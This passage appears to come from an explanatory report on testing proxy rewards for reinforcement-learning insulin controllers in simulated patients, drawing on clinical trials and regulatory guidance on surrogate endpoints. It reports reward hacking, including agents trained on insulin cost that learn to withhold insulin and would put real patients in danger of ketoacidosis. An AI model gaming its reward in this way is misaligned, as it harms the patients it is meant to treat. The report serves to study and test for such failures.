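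The study also tried a simpler shield with fixed rules, which reduced lows but caused so many highs that PPO-Lag's average risk rose from 5.49 to 9.35. One rule triggers a correction bolus when glucose is above 250 mg/dL and less than 2 units of earlier insulin are still active. Safeguards like this need to be scaled to the patient, as doses do, because 2 units lower glucose by about 53 mg/dL in adult#005 but by 225 in child#003. With almost 2 units still active, the child may need no correction.

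If the predictive shield's forecasts are rarely more than 10 mg/dL too high, the actions it allows are guaranteed to rarely lead to glucose below 70 mg/dL within the forecast period. It is uncertain whether the forecasts are that accurate. Their root-mean-square error was 4.4 mg/dL in the main test, but a separate test comparing personalised weights with fixed ones found average errors of 30 mg/dL for children with type 1 diabetes, 16 for adolescents and 13 for adults. The paper doesn't reconcile these figures. In the separate test, personalised weights reduced the error in type 1 patients by only 2–4%. It is also unclear whether the forecasting model was trained on records from the test patients, which would have given the shield information that the agents lacked.

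PCPO's result is the most informative for an experiment on misspecified rewards. Its type 1 patients had a high-glucose rate of 36.7% without the shield and 36.9% with it. The shield can only choose among the agent's own proposals, so it may do little for a patient whose agent has learned to withhold insulin.

### How the patient changes the effect of a proxy

A penalty on insulin can be nearly harmless for one patient and harmful for another. The section on reference controllers showed how such a penalty shrinks the correction dose for a patient at 190 mg/dL with a target of 120 mg/dL. The same calculation gives very different results for the two patients from the start of this section.

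| Weight on insulin, $r$ | Glucose after correction, child#003 (mg/dL) | Glucose after correction, adult#005 (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 161 |
| 6,500 | 144 | 183 |

With $r$ at 6,500, the child is well within range but the adult is still hyperglycaemic. The adult needs more than four times as much insulin for the same fall in glucose, so the penalty discourages treating the adult far more than treating the child. An experimenter who tested only child#003 would approve this reward. Errors towards overdosing harm the child more, because one extra unit that would be a minor mistake for the adult is an emergency for the child.

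Whether Pan and colleagues' result counts as reward hacking can also depend on the patient. If a larger network gave 10% more insulin and prevented 0.3 emergency visits a year, the avoided visits would save \$405 a year at their prices. The extra insulin would cost \$187 a year for child#003 and \$798 for adult#005. The true reward would therefore rise for the child, whose treatment becomes cheaper, and fall for the adult, whose treatment becomes more expensive.

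Neither of the two published proxy experiments seems to have varied the patient. Pan and colleagues vary the network, and Laidlaw and colleagues vary the safeguard and the random seed. Both report each policy's true reward without breaking it down by patient. The small spread between Laidlaw and colleagues' five training runs therefore reflects chance differences in training, not how much the harm would differ between patients. The policy would probably harm all 30 patients, because all of them need insulin, but the amount of harm may vary. With a large penalty for ending a run, an agent trained on insulin cost would have to give 29 of the patients at least enough insulin to stay below 1,000 mg/dL, but could give adolescent#002 none.

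Laidlaw and colleagues require a proxy to correlate with the true reward, and that correlation also depends on the patient. If a controller leaves one patient's glucose high after meals and another's low overnight, the correlation could be positive for the first patient and negative for the second.

Testing on new patients can also make a bad proxy reward look good. In Kwon and colleagues' type 1 results, CPO without a shield had a 12.4% rate of hypoglycaemic events and a 0.3% rate of hyperglycaemic ones. If an agent overdoses unfamiliar patients, adding a penalty for insulin to its reward might improve their treatment by offsetting the overdosing, even if the penalty harmed the patient it trained on.

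### Whether 30 or 300 patients are enough

Emerson and colleagues trained and tested on three patients, the one of median weight in each age group. Median weight is a sensible way to choose typical patients, but it leaves out the extremes, where a proxy reward is most likely to behave differently.

Testing all 30 is better, but 30 is still a small sample. If a proxy harms 2% of patients, there is a 55% chance that a random group of 30 contains none of them. In a group of 300, the size of the original simulator's full population, that chance is about 0.2%. Computing power doesn't prevent larger tests. In a thesis on virtual clinical trials, Reenberg compared two closed-loop algorithms on a million virtual participants over a simulated year, in 82 minutes on a high-performance computer.

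But these probabilities apply only to people like the virtual patients. Drawing more patients from the same distributions makes the estimated failure rate more precise, but it can't correct any errors in those distributions or add the daily changes in insulin sensitivity that the 2008 version lacks. Fox and colleagues also point out that the population doesn't distinguish patients by gender or ethnicity, so nobody can use it to check whether a method works equally well for every group.

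### A testing protocol

The following protocol is a suggestion for a proxy experiment with the 30 simglucose patients.

1. Run every patient for a full episode without insulin, and record who crosses the limits that end a run. This identifies adolescent#002 before any training.
2. Divide the patients into five groups of six, with two from each age group. Train on four groups, test on the fifth, and rotate until every patient has been in the test group once.
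3. Choose network settings, checkpoints and penalty strengths using only the training patients. Fox and colleagues tuned their settings on child#001, adolescent#004 and adult#001, so those three would no longer count as new patients.
4. List everything the agent or its safeguards receive about a test patient, such as body weight, basal rate or past records.
5. Train one agent on the proxy and another on the true reward, with the same patients and seeds. Test both on each new patient, alongside a reference controller tuned for that patient, with identical meals and sensor noise.
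6. Report the results patient by patient, including the worst one, the number who do worse than under the reference controller, and any catastrophic failures.
7. Repeat the test with each patient's insulin sensitivity raised and lowered by, say, 30%, and then with sensitivity that changes during the run.

Comparing the proxy-trained agent with one trained on the true reward separates the harm done by the proxy from the harm done by changing patients. Suppose the agent trained on the true reward has an average risk of 6 on the training patients and 9 on new ones, while the proxy-trained agent has 12 and 13. The proxy then adds 4 points of risk for new patients, the difference between 9 and 13. The 7-point difference between 6 and 13 also includes the 3 points added by changing patients.

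Results by patient matter because an average can hide serious harm. If a proxy lowers risk by 1 point for 29 patients and raises it by 25 for the last, average risk still falls. More test runs per patient don't solve this, since a hundred runs on adult#001 give a more precise result for only that patient.

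## Asking whether the true reward stands for patients' health

People with type 1 diabetes want to keep their eyesight and kidneys, avoid passing out from low blood sugar, live long, and think about their disease as little as possible. The Magni health-risk formula, which Laidlaw and colleagues use as the true reward, is itself a proxy for these goals. A better score means better health only if the formula tracks those outcomes.

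### Surrogate endpoints

Drug trials face the same problem because blindness and kidney failure take decades to develop. Researchers therefore often measure a surrogate endpoint instead of a clinical endpoint, which directly measures how a patient feels, functions or survives. According to FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, US law defines a surrogate endpoint as a marker that predicts clinical benefit but is "not itself a direct measurement" of it. Blood pressure, for example, is a surrogate for strokes.

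Under the standard in the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), researchers need a plausible mechanism to validate a surrogate and, in most cases, several randomized trials in which a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicted its effect on the outcome. Observational studies can add supporting evidence but generally aren't enough on their own.

The working group's example of a failed surrogate comes from heart medicine. After a heart attack, patients with more than ten premature heartbeats an hour have a higher risk of sudden death. Three drugs substantially reduced premature beats but markedly increased mortality in randomized trials.

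This closely resembles reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. Among ordinary patients, having few premature beats was correlated with survival, just as low insulin spending is correlated with low risk under an ordinary controller. The correlation with survival didn't hold once doctors gave drugs to reduce the beats directly. A glucose score could fail in the same way, even if it predicts complications well in patients on ordinary treatment.

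### HbA1c and the 1993 trial

The glucose measure with the best evidence is HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over roughly two to three months. The evidence for type 1 diabetes comes mainly from the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT), whose results appeared in *The effect of intensive treatment of diabetes on the development and progression* (1993).

The trial randomly assigned 1,441 patients to one of two treatments. The conventional group took one or two insulin injections a day. The intensive group used a pump or took at least three injections a day, checked their glucose often, and aimed for near-normal levels. Half the patients had no eye damage at the start, and the rest had mild damage. The trial followed them for an average of 6.5 years and ended early because the benefit was clear.

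HbA1c averaged about 7% in the intensive group and 9% in the conventional group. The intensive group had much less damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves.

| Outcome | Reduction with intensive treatment |
|---|---|
| New eye disease, in patients who had none | 76% |
| Worsening of mild eye disease | 54% |
| Small amounts of protein in the urine, an early sign of kidney damage | 39% |
| Larger amounts of protein in the urine | 54% |
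| Nerve disease | 60% |

*Practical steps to improving the management of type 1 diabetes* reports that the difference in HbA1c accounts for more than 90% of this benefit. Nearly all of the benefit therefore seems to go with lower glucose, which matters for validation because a treatment could instead lower HbA1c and protect the eyes by two unrelated routes.

Intensive treatment also made severe hypoglycaemia more frequent. *Risk of Severe Hypoglycemia in Type 1 Diabetes Over 30 Years* reports 61.2 episodes per 100 patient-years in the intensive group and 18.7 in the conventional group. The difference is about two extra episodes per patient every five years, which HbA1c doesn't measure.

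Researchers have followed most of the participants since 1994. The conventional group learned intensive treatment, and the two groups' glucose levels became similar within about five years, according to NIDDK's *Blood Glucose Control Studies for Type 1 Diabetes*. *Vascular memory* reports that by the eleventh year of follow-up, HbA1c differed by only 0.1 percentage points, yet the group that had started on intensive treatment was still doing better. With longer follow-up, that group also had 42% fewer cardiovascular events.

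This lasting effect is hard to capture with any reward that adds up risk step by step. The Magni formula assigns the same risk to an hour at 250 mg/dL whatever happened in the previous ten years, but in people, several years of high glucose seem to do harm that later good control doesn't fully undo.

### ACCORD, where lower HbA1c came with more deaths

In 2008 the ACCORD trial tested whether lowering HbA1c further would prevent heart attacks and strokes in type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin. More than 10,000 patients took part. The intensive group aimed for an HbA1c below 6% and the standard group for 7.0% to 7.9%. The investigators stopped intensive treatment after about three and a half years because 257 patients in that group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group. HbA1c in the intensive group had fallen as planned, from 8.3% to 6.4%, according to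 *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk*.

Hypoglycaemia is an obvious possible cause of the deaths, since a severe low can disturb the heart's rhythm. *Cardiovascular disease and glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* reports that lows requiring medical help affected 10.5% of the intensive group and 3.5% of the standard group. But NEJM Journal Watch notes that few of the deaths were attributable to hypoglycaemia. *Severe hypoglycaemia and absolute risk of cause-specific mortality* links severe lows to a higher risk of death in both groups. Among patients who reported a severe low, however, annual mortality was higher in the standard group, according to *Different levels of hypoglycemia in patients with type 2 diabetes*. Severe lows may therefore be partly a sign of frailty rather than a cause of death.

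The treatment itself may also have caused the excess deaths. The intensive group took more glucose-lowering drugs and gained more weight, and either could do harm that HbA1c doesn't measure. A third possible explanation is that the danger came from escalating drugs that weren't working, not from low average glucose, since the excess deaths occurred among patients whose HbA1c stayed above 7% despite intensive treatment.

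Chance could also explain the excess deaths. The relative increase was 22%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1% to 46%, and similar trials found no such excess. In one of those trials, serious lows were even more common, affecting 21.2% of the intensive group, although the trial defined them differently. The ACCORD investigators could not establish the cause, according to *Cardiac implications of hypoglycaemia in patients with diabetes*.

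ACCORD provides little direct evidence about type 1 diabetes. Its patients averaged 62 years old, and 35% had already had a cardiovascular event. The DCCT enrolled people aged 13 to 39 and excluded anyone with high blood pressure or cardiovascular disease, according to *Serum urate and cardiovascular events in the DCCT/EDIC study*. ACCORD's HbA1c target was also lower than the level the DCCT's intensive group reached, and most of its drugs aren't standard treatment for type 1.

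The two trials are compatible. HbA1c is a validated surrogate for damage to small blood vessels, whereas ACCORD measured heart attacks, strokes and deaths. Its results show that a surrogate can be valid for one outcome but predict another poorly, especially when treatment pushes the surrogate further than before.

### Two traces with the same HbA1c

A simulator has no red blood cells, so it can't produce an HbA1c result. Experimenters can estimate one from average glucose with the Glucose Management Indicator (GMI). The *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices* gives the formula:

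$$\text{GMI (\%)} = 3.31 + 0.02392 \times \text{mean glucose in mg/dL}$$

An HbA1c of 7% corresponds to an average glucose of about 154 mg/dL, and 9% to about 238. Because the formula uses only the average, very different days can get the same estimate. For example, two invented traces both average 150 mg/dL. On day C, glucose is 130 mg/dL for 18 hours and 210 for six. On day D, it is 150 for 18 hours, 250 for three and 50 for three.

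| | Day C | Day D |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose (mg/dL) | 150 | 150 |
| Estimated HbA1c | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Time in range | 75% | 75% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 0% | 12.5% |
| LBGI | 0 | 2.8 |
| Average Kovatchev risk | 4.0 | 7.8 |
| Average Magni risk (multiplier 3.5506) | 2.4 | 9.5 |

Neither HbA1c nor time in range distinguishes between these days, although three hours at 50 mg/dL could put the patient in hospital. Both risk formulas do, because they register low glucose, which does harm faster than high glucose. But the evidence for these formulas is much weaker than for HbA1c, the best-supported measure.

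The same thing happens in a published simulation, where Liu, Zhang and Zhou's PID controller left virtual adults hypoglycaemic for more than a fifth of the time. Their estimated HbA1c was 5.7%, well below what the DCCT's intensive group achieved. An agent trained to minimise HbA1c alone would push glucose even lower, as low as the simulator allowed. HbA1c works as a trial endpoint because doctors also try to prevent lows, but an agent has no such aim unless its reward includes one.

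The estimate is imperfect even for average glucose. *The Usefulness of the Glucose Management Indicator* found that in 147 people with type 1 diabetes, the GMI was too high by a median of only 0.1 percentage points, but it tended to be too low for people with high HbA1c and too high for those with low HbA1c. Some of that pattern is expected whenever two noisy measurements are compared. Diabetes associations told the FDA that people with the same HbA1c can have a wide range of average glucose levels, according to RAPS, a professional association for regulatory staff.

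Extreme policies can produce glucose levels outside the GMI formula's range. At a steady 600 mg/dL, roughly the level Laidlaw and colleagues' cost-trained agent produced, the formula gives a GMI of 17.7%. Glucose sensors generally don't read above 400 mg/dL, so no sensor data can support that figure.

### Evidence for time in range and the risk indices

The DCCT provides some evidence that time in range reflects patients' health. Its participants measured their glucose seven times on one day every three months, and in 2019 Roy Beck and colleagues used these readings to estimate time in range. Each 10-percentage-point drop was associated with a 64% higher rate of worsening eye disease and a 40% higher rate of early kidney damage.

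This strong association doesn't validate time in range as a surrogate. Patients with less time in range also had higher average glucose, so the result may mostly repeat what was already known from HbA1c. It also can't be used to decide how much weight to give low glucose, since eye disease develops from high glucose.

Most of the newer evidence concerns type 2 diabetes. The 2025 consensus statement links time in range to small-vessel complications mainly in people with type 2, and not all of the studies it covers agree. *Time in Range and Adverse Outcomes in Type 2 Diabetes* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pools studies published up to November 2025 to estimate the effect of each 10-point increase in time in range, but also only for type 2.

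The low blood glucose index (LBGI) is the better candidate proxy for severe lows. Kovatchev's group found in the 1990s that adults with type 1 diabetes and a high LBGI had more severe lows over the following months. This supports using the index as a warning sign in people treating themselves in the usual way, but it doesn't show that halving the LBGI halves severe lows. The high-glucose half of the formula needs separate evidence.

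The Magni risk has less evidence to support it, because its constants were set without outcome data. The DCCT measured both eye disease and severe lows, so researchers could use it to estimate how heavily to weight an hour of low glucose relative to an hour of high glucose. They would still have to decide how many severe lows are worth accepting to prevent one case of eye disease.

### What regulators accept

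The US and European drug regulators have had to decide which glucose measures count as evidence of benefit. The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2023) is still a draft, and the agency cited it as one in May 2026. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on clinical investigation of medicinal products in the treatment or prevention* (2023) took effect in January 2024.

| Measure | FDA draft | EMA guideline |
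|---|---|---|
| HbA1c | Primary endpoint for glucose control | Primary endpoint |
| Severe lows that require help | Clinical endpoint, preferred for claims about hypoglycaemia | Fewer can support a claim of superiority if HbA1c doesn't rise |
| Glucose below 54 mg/dL | Surrogate for effects such as confusion and poor coordination | Documented lows fall under the same rule as severe ones |
| Time in range | Not acceptable as a primary endpoint | Secondary endpoint |
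| Lower insulin dose alone | Not sufficient | Not a relevant endpoint |

The last row is directly relevant to using insulin cost as a reward. Neither regulator counts a lower insulin dose as a benefit unless the patient gains in some other way, and the EMA warns that cutting the dose in people who make no insulin could increase the risk of ketoacidosis. The FDA accepts fewer daily injections as a possible benefit because patients notice the difference.

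The FDA's rule on lows would also be useful in a simulator. A treatment can reduce hypoglycaemia by letting average glucose rise, so the agency wants the two groups being compared to have nearly equal HbA1c. The estimated difference should be no more than 0.1 percentage points, with the upper confidence limit below 0.3. By the GMI formula, those limits are about 4 and 13 mg/dL of average glucose. Fox and colleagues' agent causes fewer lows than PID control, but a reader would want to know whether its average glucose was within 4 mg/dL of the PID controller's before concluding that it doses more safely.

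The FDA prefers to measure both the total rate of low-glucose episodes and the share of people who have at least one. Applied to a simulator, the second measure would show what share of virtual patients a policy endangers.

The Critical Path Institute's *21st Century Trials in New-Onset Type 1 Diabetes* (2025) reports on a June 2025 workshop that the non-profit held with the FDA. FDA participants were open to CGM measures as secondary endpoints, but data clearly linking these measures to how patients feel, function or survive were still lacking. Participants also noted that better pumps and sensors leave trials less room to show an effect on HbA1c, which makes CGM measures more attractive.

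The FDA has a category between validated and unproven for measures that are "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. A simulated risk score doesn't have this status, but C-peptide, a marker of how much insulin the body still makes, does. That is enough for accelerated approval, after which the company must confirm the benefit. In late June 2026 the FDA gave this kind of approval to Tzield for people who already have type 1 diabetes.

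These rules cover drugs, not dosing algorithms. The EMA guideline excludes pumps, and FDA's *Submitting Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data in Clinical Trials* (2026) excludes closed-loop systems and sets no standard definitions for CGM endpoints. Their reasoning about evidence still applies, but nobody can cite them as approval of a particular score for a controller.

### What a simulated patient doesn't experience

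The UVA/Padova equations don't model the eyes, kidneys or nerves, so simulated runs can't show complications there, however long they last. At the DCCT's intensive-treatment rate, severe lows would occur about once in every 60 ten-day runs, or about 150 times in the 9,000 runs that Fox and colleagues did for each method. But a low is severe when the person needs help, and the simulator outputs only a glucose level. That isn't enough to identify a severe low, because at 50 mg/dL some people manage and others lose consciousness.

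The simulators don't model patients' fear of hypoglycaemia, which the FDA says is often a significant barrier to reaching glucose goals. After a frightening low overnight, a real patient may eat more before bed, raise the pump's glucose target or switch the pump off. A simulated patient's behaviour doesn't change, so a policy that causes one bad low on the first day still gets credit for nine days of good control that a real patient might not have allowed.

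The true reward also omits the burden of use. If two agents had the same average risk, but one required the patient to eat a snack four times a day and once at three in the morning, most people would choose the other. The EMA recommends asking patients about quality of life in insulin trials, partly to help interpret CGM results, and the workshop favoured simple counts such as injections or correction doses per day. An experimenter can't measure a virtual patient's quality of life, but could easily count the snacks, meal entries and alarms under each policy.

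### What an experimenter can claim from the score

The safest claim is that, in these virtual patients, training on one reward raised or lowered another by a certain amount. Claims about patients' health need more evidence, but this claim is enough for testing a method for preventing reward hacking. Such a test needs a fixed true reward that the agent doesn't train on, and any reasonable formula can serve as that reward.

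Large failures can be judged harmful with the least validation of the true reward. A real patient treated by Laidlaw and colleagues' cost-trained agent would be in mortal danger from ketoacidosis. Ordinary medical knowledge about going without insulin is enough to call this harmful, without validating the Magni risk.

Evidence from the DCCT can help interpret moderate differences in average glucose. If one policy keeps a virtual patient at an average of 154 mg/dL and another at 238, the difference is about the same as that between the trial's two groups. If it lasted for years, it would probably mean more eye disease under the second policy. It would also be reasonable to expect more frequent severe lows under the first policy, unless the glucose traces show otherwise.

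Small differences in a risk score don't support claims about patients' health. Liu and colleagues' Max-Min method beat the better-trained version of ORPO by about 0.02 points of risk per step. No trial has linked a change of that size to anything a patient would notice.

When one policy has fewer lows and another has fewer highs, which one scores better depends on the weights in the formula. The claim that one policy is better is stronger if it does better on both. Fox and colleagues' agent with meal boluses does better on both than the basal-bolus formula, but their agent without meal information doesn't do better on both than PID control. Its lower Magni risk is therefore an improvement only for someone who accepts Magni's weights.

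An experimenter can check how much a conclusion depends on the true reward's formula by rescoring the same runs with the Kovatchev risk, time below 54 mg/dL, time in range and average glucose. This requires no new simulations, since the glucose traces are already saved. If the ranking of policies changes, the experimenter should report which measure favours which policy.

### Human trials of learned controllers

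Only trials in people can show whether a learned controller improves health, and most reinforcement-learning controllers haven't reached that stage. Zhao and colleagues name safety and training efficiency among the obstacles. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a 2026 review of controllers that need no meal announcements, describes a reinforcement-learning system that its developers evaluated on virtual patients.

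Hospital records offer an intermediate step. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* trained an agent on records from 5,228 patients and tested it on 920 others, plus 649 from a separate dataset. The agent's estimated reward was higher than the clinicians' in both tests. Its average dosing error was 0.9 units in the first test group, compared with 1.97 for clinicians, and in later rounds it matched or exceeded senior clinicians on ratings such as safety and acceptability. But these results compare recommendations, not the health of patients who received them. Reward estimates from records can also be far too high, as the experiment with binned simglucose data showed.

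A few learned systems have dosed people. In 2023 Guangyu Wang and colleagues reported a feasibility trial of a reinforcement-learning system in 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Average daily glucose fell from about 200 to 155 mg/dL, but there was no comparison group, and glucose often improves in hospital anyway. In 2024 Kovatchev's group ran a small crossover trial in adults with type 1 diabetes, testing a neural network trained to imitate a model-predictive controller. Time in range was about the same with both. This result supports building controllers by imitation, as Laidlaw and colleagues did for their reference policy, but the trial didn't test an agent that found its own dosing strategy by maximising a reward.

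*A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in adults with type 1 diabetes who inject their insulin. The system also learns differently from a policy trained on a reward, because Bayesian methods update their estimates as data come in.
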